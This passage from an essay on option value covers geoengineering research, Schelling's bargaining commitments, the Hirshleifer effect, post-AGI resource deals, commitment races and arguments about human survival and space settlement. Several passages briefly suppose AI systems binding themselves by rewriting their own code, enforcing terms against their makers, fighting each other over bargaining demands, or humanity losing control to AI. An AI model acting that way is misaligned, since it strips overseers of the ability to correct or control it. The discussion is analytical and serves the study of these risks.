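Many writers call this effect "moral hazard", although Wagner writes in *Geoengineering* that "mitigation deterrence" is more accurate ("mitigation" is the usual term for cutting emissions). Legal scholars disagree about how much it matters. Lin (2012) writes in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard* that geoengineering will probably undermine other climate policies. Reynolds (2014) replies in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation* that this worry is no reason to restrict research if the aim is to minimise climate risk.

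Most experiments on individuals have not found that learning about solar geoengineering reduces their mitigation efforts. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who were first told about aerosol injection bought more than the others, and the data suggested that they saw the technique as a threat.

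The way geoengineering is described seems to affect support for cutting emissions. In an American experiment, Raimi and colleagues (2019) described it to some participants as a major solution, to others as a small part of one, and to others as a likely disaster. Support for cutting emissions fell among people who read that it was a major solution, because they worried less about climate change. Support also fell among those who read that it was a likely disaster. It fell less among those who read that it was a small part of the solution.

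Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) tested the idea in a game with money at stake, in which a group had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and this mistaken fear of moral hazard led them to avoid geoengineering even though using it would have left everyone better off.

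These results are some reason to doubt that ordinary people will become less concerned about cutting emissions when they hear about the technique. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures and energy companies, whose decisions affect emissions far more and who may gain financially from delay. Hamilton quotes one American advocate who welcomed geoengineering as an alternative to "penalising ordinary Americans". People who think this way see smaller emission cuts as an advantage of the technology.

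### A later government that is too willing to use it

In the analysis so far, the next generation weighs the side effects as the present one would. Goeschl and colleagues also consider one that ignores some of them. This might happen because a frightened government seizes on a quick fix, because the scientists and companies that developed the technology lobby for its use, or because people who grew up with it mind its side effects less.

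| Share of side effects the successor ignores | Best emission cut if research goes ahead | Value of research to the present generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | +4.1 |
| 20% | 54% | +3.8 |
| 40% | 57.5% | +0.3 |
| 60% | 57.5% | -5.8 |
| All | 57.5% | -25.4 |

Research becomes harmful when the successor ignores more than about 41 per cent of the side effects. An unbiased successor uses the technology only if the climate proves sensitive, while a strongly biased one uses it whether or not it does.

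If the successor is biased, the present generation may do best to cut emissions slightly more than it would if the technology did not exist, so that the successor has less reason to use it. Goeschl and colleagues present this as a possibility that earlier writers had missed. It requires the present generation to care a good deal about the next one, and Gardiner doubts that it does. If the cuts stay at 30 per cent, research remains worthwhile unless the successor ignores more than about 67 per cent of the side effects, because the need for cooling is much greater.

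The model treats every kind of bias alike, but some are easier to call mistakes than others. A government that panics is making an error by its own standards, but a generation that will live under a slightly whiter sky may not be making any error if it cares less about the change.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon is more concerned that research will become impossible to stop. In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, she warns that research aimed at a usable technology could commit future generations to using it. PreventionWeb summarises the danger: a society can become tied to a technology that is too expensive to abandon, even if better ones exist. Once the cooling began, people would soon treat it as normal, and later generations might forget what the climate had been like before. Gardiner adds that big projects tend to continue because people want to justify past spending and because the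 institutions running them try to preserve themselves.

Research has not shown much momentum so far. McKinnon expected a Harvard team to run a prominent field experiment within a year or two. The team never released any particles, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. British researchers had cancelled a balloon test in 2012. However, a programme with factories and aircraft might be harder to stop than a small university project.

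Use of the technology would be even harder to stop, because warming would follow. Appendix 1 of Betz and Cacean's book includes a suggestion by the climate scientist Tom Wigley that injections might last no longer than a decade. That would require countries to cut emissions and find highly effective ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A government that began injections without both would leave its successors to choose between continuing them and a sudden rise in temperature.

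McKinnon also answers supporters who say research makes later use safer because a desperate government might otherwise use an untested method. She argues that a ruthless regime could use the technology to keep an unjust share of power and resources, and that a well-tested method would be more dangerous in its hands because it would be more likely to work. Asteroid deflection raises the same problem, but aerosol injection has more obvious uses for a government, which could choose the amount of cooling that suits its own farmers even if that reduced another country's rainfall.

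### Banning research or limiting it

In January 2022, more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, as Hulme, who joined them, reported in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning in *Solar Geoengineering*, arguing that the present international system cannot govern planetary-scale cooling fairly and inclusively. Their argument concerns those who would later decide whether to use the technology, and it does not depend on how well the technology works.

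The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign asks governments to commit to ending public funding for developing the technology, banning outdoor experiments, refusing patents, not using the technology even if someone else develops it, and opposing support for it in international institutions. These commitments would still allow privately funded indoor work, although it would be less profitable without patents.

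Supporters of research answer that nobody can guarantee the technique will never be used. Legal Planet's *Arguments over solar geoengineering research* (2021) gives this as one reason to study it. If a later government might spray sulphur in a panic anyway, the relevant comparison is between a tested method and an untested one. Goeschl and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the next generation cannot cool the planet at all without research. A ban might also drive research into secrecy, or leave it to countries and companies that ignored the ban.

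Research might strengthen the case for cutting emissions by showing how little the technique can do. In an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Is geoengineering research objectionable* (2021), the lawyer Daniel Bodansky and the researcher Andy Parker called research the best defence against moral hazard. This works only if governments accept an unfavourable result. An institute whose income depends on the technology will be reluctant to report one, which is a good reason to have separate teams look for the technology's faults.

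Public and private work have both grown. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. One would send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back without releasing any. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before any outdoor test. Later that year, the Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop reflective particles that it hopes governments will pay to use. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, already releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) responded to the growing investment by calling for oversight that includes people around the world and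 holds researchers to account.

Some governments have chosen to ban solar geoengineering. After Make Sunsets launched balloons from Mexico, the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Tennessee outlawed the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida made it a crime in 2025. In 2010, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a nonbinding pause on geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, but they exempted small scientific studies. A national or state ban can stop launches only within its own territory, so another country could still cool the whole planet.

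McKinnon wants rules that would let regulators slow or shut down a research programme once it began to create dangers of its own, but she does not support a moratorium. She would apply the rules even to computer modelling and laboratory work. Under a test she borrows from the philosopher Henry Shue, regulators should act if the possible losses are massive, the way they would come about is well understood, and the conditions for them are building up, even if the exact probabilities are unknown. For example, regulators might stop a programme if governments began citing it as a reason to postpone emission cuts.

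Governments could also fund studies of side effects but not aircraft or factories. Such studies could rule out a method, for example by showing that a particular chemical damages the ozone layer, but they would be less able to show that a method is safe. The climate scientist Alan Robock and others have argued that only tests large enough to count as actual use could establish how well injections work. Limiting research in this way suits people who mainly fear that a future government will be reckless, but it would leave a government in a real emergency with a method that nobody had tried at full scale.

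## Threats and early deals, where even a wise successor can gain from fewer options

In the geoengineering model, research could harm a later generation even if that generation judged perfectly, because the generation before it expected a remedy and cut emissions less. Bargaining produces this effect more directly. The successor in this section shares the current chooser's aims, reasons without error and forgets nothing. Leaving this successor an option can still do harm because other people change their behaviour when they know the option exists.

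The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", as he wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself. The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it or can get the third party to release the buyer. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, then constantly saw examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

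### Removing the power to pay a ransom

Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a warehouse unless the owner pays 6. The fire would leave the owner 10 worse off and the gang 1 worse off, since arson takes effort and carries risks. An owner who can pay will do so, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. That is the right decision once the gang has made its threat, but the gang makes the threat only because it expects this response. If the owner cannot pay, the gang would lose 1 by burning the warehouse and gain nothing, so it leaves the warehouse alone. Being able to pay therefore has an option value of -6.

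The gang also has to make its threat believable, because once the owner refuses, the gang too would rather not carry it out. Schelling observed that people who make threats of this kind need a way to commit themselves in advance, such as staking their reputation on following through. If the gang can do that and the owner will pay with probability p, the gang expects to gain 6p - (1 - p) from making the threat, which is positive when p is above 1/7.

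| Chance that the owner pays | Gang's expected gain from a threat | Does it make the threat? | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | Yes | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | Yes | 8.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | Yes | 9.2 |
| 10% | -0.3 | No | 0 |
| 0% | -1.0 | No | 0 |

The owner does worst by refusing most of the time but not quite often enough to deter the gang. Someone who means to refuse but may give in under pressure would do better to pay every time, unless they can give up the power to decide.

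Some gangs might attack anyway, because they hate the owner or have not heard that the owner cannot pay. If a fraction h of gangs would attack if not paid, an owner who cannot pay loses 10h on average, while one who always pays loses 6. Giving up the power to pay is worthwhile as long as h is below 0.6.

The owner of an option also has to give it up before the other side commits itself to a threat. Schelling warned that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if that commitment has already been made. He gave examples of institutions that remove the option in advance. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and locks. Yale did not let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it. The secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which makes votes harder to sell but also protects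 voters from coercion.

Schelling also suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, a law requiring the authorities to confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives at once, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with. Families might well support such a law, if it were effective, before they knew whom kidnappers would choose. But a family whose relative was kidnapped anyway would want its freedom back, and would be right about its own interests. The government could accept this and still refuse, because other families are safer if kidnappers expect no exceptions.

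Being able to give up an option can also help in friendly dealings. Schelling pointed out that companies' legal "right" to be sued lets them borrow money and sign contracts, because without it nobody could rely on their promises. Some people have proposed legal rights for AI systems on similar grounds. When a promise can't be made binding, both sides can lose. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but keep them captive because they would still be free to go to the police.

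Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, gives everyday examples of limits that help. People trust one another partly because their faces give away their feelings, and they would rather hire an accountant who doesn't know how to hack their accounts. Every benefit on her list comes from dealing with others, and she knows of no situation in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off with fewer abilities.

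### Deals that require shared ignorance

Waiting for information can also prevent a good agreement, even when nobody makes threats. Suppose two parties have equal chances of winning control of 100 units of a resource, and the loser will have nothing. Each values its holdings by their square root, so additional units matter less to a party that already has many. If they agree now to share equally, each is sure of 50 units, worth √50, or about 7.07. If they wait, each gets a value of either 10 or 0, which averages 5. They cannot wait and share afterwards, because the winner will then have nothing to gain by giving half away.

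Leaving the matter open therefore has an option value of about -2.07 for each party, although neither makes a mistake. The winner who refuses to share has the same values that made sharing attractive beforehand. Since 25 guaranteed units would be worth 5, the same as waiting, each party would give up as many as 25 of its 50 units to sign before the result is known.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considered people with claims to a future corn harvest, some of whom will have more corn if one event happens and some if another does. If they dislike risk, they can insure one another by trading claims before they know which event will happen. Announcing the event before they trade prevents this, because nobody will insure a person against a loss that is already certain. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community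 would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until it had traded. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that one person's learning leaves other people's behaviour unchanged.

Hirshleifer added that the harm disappears if people trade before the news arrives, and that information may also help them produce more, a gain that has to be weighed against the lost insurance. In the example of the 100 units, suppose that knowing the result would let the winner multiply the total by g. Waiting is then worth ½√(100g), which is above 7.07 only if g is more than 2. But if the parties sign first and learn afterwards, each gets √(50g), which is better than waiting for any value of g. So when the parties can sign first and still benefit from learning, they do best to agree on shares in advance and decide how to use the resources once they know more.

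Later work shows that the effect depends on the circumstances. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns everything. *The Two Faces of Information* examines an economy without insurance contracts, where public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder to share risks through markets. Information does harm overall only when the loss from reduced risk sharing is larger than the gain from self-protection.

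### Agreements about the world after advanced AI

Many people who expect AI to transform the world think humanity should put off permanent decisions until it has had time to learn and reflect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for making exceptions for some deals that the parties will accept only before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, reveals who has come out ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

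In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values its holdings by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives just enough to be as well off as it would be with the gamble.

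| Stronger side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

If the odds are even today and either side will pull ahead to 90 per cent within a year, the surplus will fall from 98 to 60 per cent. Forethought proves a general version of this. The two sides' best forecast of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, but a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. Delay therefore shrinks the surplus on average, even if one side is already ahead. The stronger side may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough to sign now and still gain from the deal.

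The gain depends heavily on how much the two sides dislike risk. With square roots in place of logarithms, the surplus falls to about 49 per cent at even odds and 2 per cent at odds of 99 to 1. A government that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would gain nothing by giving up its gamble for an even split. The two sides also need roughly compatible forecasts. With logarithms, they could agree on an equal split unless each put its own chance of winning above about 92 per cent. With square roots, the limit is about 70 per cent.

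Forethought also considers deals between individuals. If nobody knows whether space resources will go on sale, someone comfortable with risk could insure someone who is not. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the resources go on sale and 10 if they do not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob values his holdings by their logarithm. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the good case and she gives him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount Bob would consider equally good rises from 32 to about 35. People might also trade on moral questions. Someone who thinks resources would matter far more if a particular moral theory proved correct could buy a larger share in that event from someone who does not. An AI system that both trust could judge whether the theory is correct.

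All of these deals work only if the winner keeps its word. If the winner of the 100 units can back out, the agreement is worth no more than waiting. Private parties may be able to go to court, but courts often will not enforce a promise of income that a person has no right to yet, and no court can compel a great power. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step while monitoring each other, build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their own makers, or jointly create an enforcement body. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. The methods would be new when the parties first had to rely on them, and one side might be able to gain a decisive advantage in secret.

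A more basic worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People might likewise sell their claims to future resources and have no way to earn them back.

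Forethought proposes several safeguards. Only people who could show that they understood a deal could enter it. An impartial judge could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Rules could forbid using the resources for weapons, and treaties could last for a limited period and then be renegotiated. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent would prove. But a party that had grown stronger by the time a treaty was renegotiated could demand better terms, so both parties might race to become the stronger one.

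A cap on how much anyone can stake may be the most robust safeguard. Forethought mentions 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim as a possible figure. Suppose, in the 100-unit example, that each party promises to put 10 per cent of whatever it ends up with into a pool that they split equally. The winner then has 95 units and the loser 5, so the deal is worth (√95 + √5)/2, or about 6.0. The capped deal keeps nearly half the gain from equal sharing, because the first few units matter most to the loser. The cap also limits what either party can lose if the deal is a mistake.

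Cancellation clauses are harder to design. One party to every bet regrets it afterwards, so a judge has to tell a foolish agreement from an unlucky one. If the judge wrongly released the winner half the time, an equal split would be worth about 6.0 instead of 7.07.

Commenting on a summary that Forethought and finm posted as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why people who can build a trustworthy cancellation clause should not use the same mechanism for the whole deal, agreeing now only on general principles of exchange and letting wiser people work out the terms later. He suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any in the paper. Leaving the terms open would avoid locking in today's mistakes in detail, but it works only if the winner does not control the interpretation. Otherwise, a winner with 100 units will find reasons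 why fairness requires it to keep 90. The parties can safely leave the terms open if they have already settled who will decide them and made sure that the winner cannot replace that judge.

A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes*, the LessWrong version of the summary, thinks some agents would not need to sign anything in advance. They could work out afterwards what they would have agreed to and honour it, as if an insurer collected premiums and paid claims after the fires. If both parties were like this and knew it, each could count on the 7.07 without a contract. The commenter accepts that early deals would still be useful with other kinds of agents, provided better reasoning could override the deals later.

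On Forethought's post, the commenter OscarD worried that an early deal dividing space between two powers could lead to threats and war, and preferred that they build one AI system together. Michael Dickens replied that if the two governments were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligent AI until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

Forethought's general case for early deals is that both sides gain and nobody else suffers. That is plausible for a bet between Annie and Bob, but much less so for a treaty in which two governments divide most of the future's resources, because other countries and later generations would have no part in the negotiations. Forethought argues that these outsiders would also be better off with two powers than with one, since a single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone. This may be true, but it does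 not show that the two governments are entitled to those resources.

### Binding oneself too early

If a binding commitment brings an advantage, everyone has a reason to commit first. Schelling described two people who bargain by letter and are bound by their final offers once they sign them. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible prices, and the sale fails although both wanted it.

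*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post especially concerned with AI systems, generalises this danger. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats whenever they are likely to succeed. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever learns of the commitment later. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at about the same time, they crash.

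A simple example shows how the race to commit can leave everyone worse off. Two parties have 100 units to divide. Each can wait, or bind itself now to accept no less than 70. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. A party does better on average by committing if the other has less than a 40 per cent chance of doing so. If each commits 40 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it commits. They then fight 16 per cent of the time and get 42 units each on average. If neither could commit, each would get 50, so the power to commit has an option value of -8 for each party when both have it.

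The parties can reach the same result without greed. The post describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but rely on different theories of fair bargaining. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they must divide 100 units and one has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the side that can use everything and 33 to the other. If one system has bound itself to demand 67 and the other to demand 50, each will regard the other as a bully, and they may go to war over a difference they could have discussed beforehand.

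According to the post, even intelligent agents have a reason to commit before they have thought enough to see this danger, because thinking longer gives a rival time to commit first. People rarely ruin themselves in this way, partly because, according to Schelling, people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Most attempts are ambiguous, and the fear that both sides will commit at once also discourages them. But an AI system might be able to bind itself far more firmly by changing its own code. The post presents the danger as a serious possibility, not as the expected outcome.

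In both early deals and commitment races, parties bind themselves before learning more. Parties to a deal know each other's terms and choose compatible commitments, while those in a race commit separately, and each gains most by acting before it knows what the other has done.

### Keeping commitments open to revision

An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best at the outset, even when later evidence makes another act look better. This makes its threats and refusals credible, but it can also tie the agent to a plan made while overlooking a crucial possibility. One proposed remedy builds on updatelessness but has agents make commitments that they will revise if they discover something important that they had never considered.

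Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose a middle course. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks how likely it should have considered that possibility at the outset. It then follows the plan it would have chosen on that basis, so it can still keep a commitment even when breaking it now looks better.

In one version of Chicken, a driver named Alice faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and the opponent goes straight, and nothing if the opponent swerves. An ordinary opponent will swerve if it predicts that Alice never will, so she commits to going straight. She has not considered that some opponents might go straight whatever she does. The possibility occurs to her only when she sees her opponent going straight.

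A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought such reckless opponents were before the game began. If she decides the probability was c, never swerving had an expected loss of 10c, compared with a loss of 1 from swerving whenever the opponent keeps going. She therefore swerves if c is above 1/10. If c is 1/20, she keeps her commitment and crashes, because the reputation for never swerving was worth that risk.

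The main objection is that revisable commitments give up bargaining power. If Alice would swerve on discovering that reckless opponents exist, an ordinary opponent can predict this and act like a reckless one. The opponent keeps going, Alice swerves, and she loses 1, although the same opponent would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues accept this objection and show that an agent cannot always both follow the plan it now believes was best at the outset and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They also describe a version of the agent that returns to its original plan whenever revising it would let others take advantage, but they prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

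Their preference makes sense if Alice's revised estimate is sound. Suppose that 1 in 5 opponents are reckless. An open-minded Alice loses 1 every time, mostly to imitators, while a closed-minded one loses 10 a fifth of the time, or 2 on average. Her concessions do less damage than the crashes they avoid. But the race to commit can return in the choice of whether to stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded if others would find a fixed plan easier to predict and so take it more seriously.

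The remedy also depends on how well Alice can estimate c after the fact, perhaps while an opponent tries to influence her. The warehouse owner would have the same problem if some gangs turned out to enjoy arson and would burn the building unless paid. If fewer than 60 per cent of gangs are like that, the owner should keep refusing, even though the gang at the door may be one of them. Ordinary gangs therefore have a reason to make the owner think the percentage is higher. Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

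## Human survival and the decision to settle space

Human extinction is irreversible, whereas an agent that commits itself too early can sometimes revise its commitment. Some philosophers conclude that even people who doubt whether humanity's future will be good should want humanity to survive, because later generations will know more and can make better decisions.

The most important of those later decisions may be whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a civilisation that spread to other planets could contain vastly more beings than one that stayed on Earth. For anyone who counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, nearly all the good or harm humanity might still do therefore lies in futures where it settles space.

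Settling space could do harm because settlers might take animals that suffer with them, or build conscious machines as tools and not care about their welfare. People also disagree about how much happiness would make up for such suffering. On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, so a huge civilisation could be a disaster even if most of its members were content.

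### The argument in premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Rozendal (2019) quotes this argument in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*. Bostrom thought the best way to preserve this ability was to ensure that a future humanity would have great powers and tend to use them wisely. That requires preventing any existential catastrophe, by which he meant extinction or a permanent and drastic failure to achieve what humanity could. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative uncertainty*, added that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population.

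Rozendal examines the part of the argument that concerns extinction and sets it out as follows:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly.
3. So there is great option value in preserving and improving that ability.
4. Preventing extinction preserves, and ideally improves, that ability.
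5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal rejects the second premise. An asset usually has a high option value if its owner is unsure whether they will need it and could not get it back after losing it. Human civilisation more or less meets both conditions. Another intelligent species might evolve in the several hundred million years that the Earth will stay habitable, but nobody could choose to bring humanity back. The owner must also be able to act on what they learn, and Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest on this point.

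The same objection could apply to the fourth premise. People must survive to steer the future well, but survival does not ensure that they will. Bostrom calls for a humanity that is wise as well as alive, so the objection is weaker against him than against people who cite him in support of survival alone.

Rozendal sorts possible future societies by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. The ability to change course includes the ability to coordinate.

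| | Able to change course | Unable to change course |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated to** | Option value, but the future is probably good anyway | No option value, and the future may be bad |
| **Not motivated to** | No option value, and the future may be bad | No option value, and the future may be bad |

Only a society that is wise, powerful and well coordinated can use the option to end humanity, but such a society has probably avoided most of the disasters that would make anyone want to use it. Rozendal allows for rare exceptions, in which such a society finds good reason to expect harm and has no better way to prevent it. He adds that a few ambitious people could also gain the power to end humanity while things were going extremely well.

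### What later generations would have to do better

Brauner and Grosse-Holz had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by asking what it would take for our descendants to reject space settlement for moral reasons. To decide better than we could, our descendants would need better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons.

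Our descendants might well have some of these advantages. Later generations have rejected many values that earlier ones thought obviously correct, so we should expect to be wrong about some things too. Our descendants will probably also know more science and make better forecasts, which could help even someone who shares only part of their aims. If we care about one thing and they care equally about that and two others, they might still achieve more of the one thing than we could.

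But descendants who surpass us in one respect may still settle space when they should not. They would have to recognise that settlement would be bad, care enough to give up its economic rewards, and stop anyone else from going. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe this as a threshold that descendants have to cross in every respect, so progress that falls short of it adds nothing. Coordination alone could be hard. If 20 independent powers could each launch settlers, and each had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all would hold back would be only 36 per cent.

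The people who cross this threshold are also those whose settlements would do the least harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented figures. They suppose settlers are equally likely to be indifferent to what we care about or to have exactly the values we would have after ideal reflection. They also suppose this reflection is equally likely to lead us to a suffering-focused view or to a balanced one that values creating good things too.

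| | Indifferent settlers | Good settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection supports a suffering-focused view | -100 | -10 |
| Reflection supports a balanced view | -5 | +100 |

If everyone settles space, the average is -3.75. If good settlers stay at home when settlement would be bad, the -10 becomes 0 and the average rises by 2.5, to -1.25. The option to refrain removes only 10 of the 115 units of harm in the table, because the indifferent settlers, who cause the rest, do not want to use it.

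The option to refrain adds the most value when the average outcome is already good. If the chance of good settlers rises to 75 per cent, refraining adds 3.75 to an average that is already well above zero. If the chance falls to 25 per cent, refraining adds only 1.25, and the average is still about -27.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations more fully. When they gave the value of the future a 90 per cent interval of -0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option to refrain was worth 0.07. For comparison, if the value of the future follows a bell curve centred on zero with that interval, descendants who refrained exactly when settlement would be bad would add about 0.22. The model's result is about a third of that, which fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's description of the value as "fairly moderate". They stress that it depends heavily on a person's moral and factual assumptions.

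Lukas Gloor makes the same objection from a suffering-focused standpoint, in a passage collected in the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. He is answering people who think that even a small credence in more optimistic moral views, perhaps 1 to 20 per cent, makes preventing extinction a top priority, and who want to ensure survival now and leave moral philosophy to later generations. Gloor replies that this protects a suffering-focused person only if careful altruists end up in control, the outcome that worries such a person least. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before compassionate people can intervene.

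Gloor still gives option value some weight. Some danger would remain even after long reflection, and later generations might discover that failing to act would allow more suffering than acting would cause. He thinks these possibilities make survival considerably more important to a suffering-focused person, but not enough to make it the top priority for someone who gives optimistic views little credence.

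Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same post, explains how people might lose the option. If settlers leave before humanity has reflected together on its values, the distances between their civilisations could make later agreement very difficult. Two settlements 1,000 light years apart would need 2,000 years to exchange a message and a reply. People might also permanently lose control to AI systems. In both cases, humanity could survive for a very long time with no one able to call off the settlement of space.

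### Refraining and the wider menu

Leaving later generations able to refrain from settling space is easily confused with leaving them everything that survival makes possible, which includes settlement by careless or cruel people. The first can be useful even if the second is not.

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that leaving future people a choice can be harmful, but they think the option not to settle space is very unlikely to be. It would be harmful, they write, only if our descendants gave up settlement on moral grounds in exactly the cases where we would have judged it good.

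This condition for harm is a little too strict. Refusing to settle would be harmful if the settlements given up were good on average, even if some were bad. In the table above, rightly refusing a bad settlement gains 10 and wrongly refusing a good one loses 100, so refusals would do more harm than good if more than one in eleven were mistaken. Still, a society that turned down the wealth of other planets would probably have thought hard about it, and the more likely error is to settle too readily.

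The next table uses invented figures for four kinds of future to separate the two claims. The balanced view subtracts suffering from happiness, while the suffering-focused view counts each unit of suffering twenty times. Extinction counts as zero on both.

| Who settles space | Chance | Happiness | Suffering | Balanced view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and united people | 40% | 100 | 6 | +94 | -20 |
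| Well-meaning but divided people | 30% | 50 | 10 | +40 | -150 |
| Indifferent agents | 28% | 10 | 15 | -5 | -290 |
| Cruel agents | 2% | 0 | 100 | -100 | -2,000 |
| Average if all of them settle | | | | +46 | -174 |
| Average if the wise refrain when settlement is bad | | | | +46 | -166 |

Suppose the wise reach whichever moral view is right. If the balanced view is right, they settle space, and the option to refrain is worth nothing. If the suffering-focused view is right, they stay at home, which is worth 8. The option to refrain does no harm on either view, but the wider set of options is worth +46 on the balanced view and -166 on the suffering-focused one. A suffering-focused person can therefore agree that the option to refrain is valuable and still think that survival, with everything it allows, makes things worse in expectation.

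The table also shows that people with opposite views about survival can agree on improving institutions. If better institutions turned a third of the divided futures into wise and united ones, the average would rise by 5.4 on the balanced view and by 15 on the suffering-focused view. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would increase the average by about 0.5 on the balanced view but reduce it by about 1.7 on the suffering-focused view.

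The critics recommend improving the future and do not argue for making extinction more likely. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* says so explicitly, and advises people to devote some effort to making the future better if humanity survives. Rozendal argues that reducing most extinction risks may be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the future is worse than nothing. Wars and pandemics are much more likely to cause a partial collapse than to kill everyone, and he expects the world that recovered to be worse than the one before the collapse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and international cooperation, which would help prevent other bad futures.

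The pessimist's calculation also does not give anyone the authority to act on it for everyone else. It depends on a moral view that many people reject, and extinction would leave nobody to discover that the view was wrong.

### How often aims would be opposed

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that giving our descendants more options is good on most moral views that count everyone's welfare. Their main reason is that our descendants are much more likely to have aims that match ours, or are unrelated to them, than aims opposite to ours.

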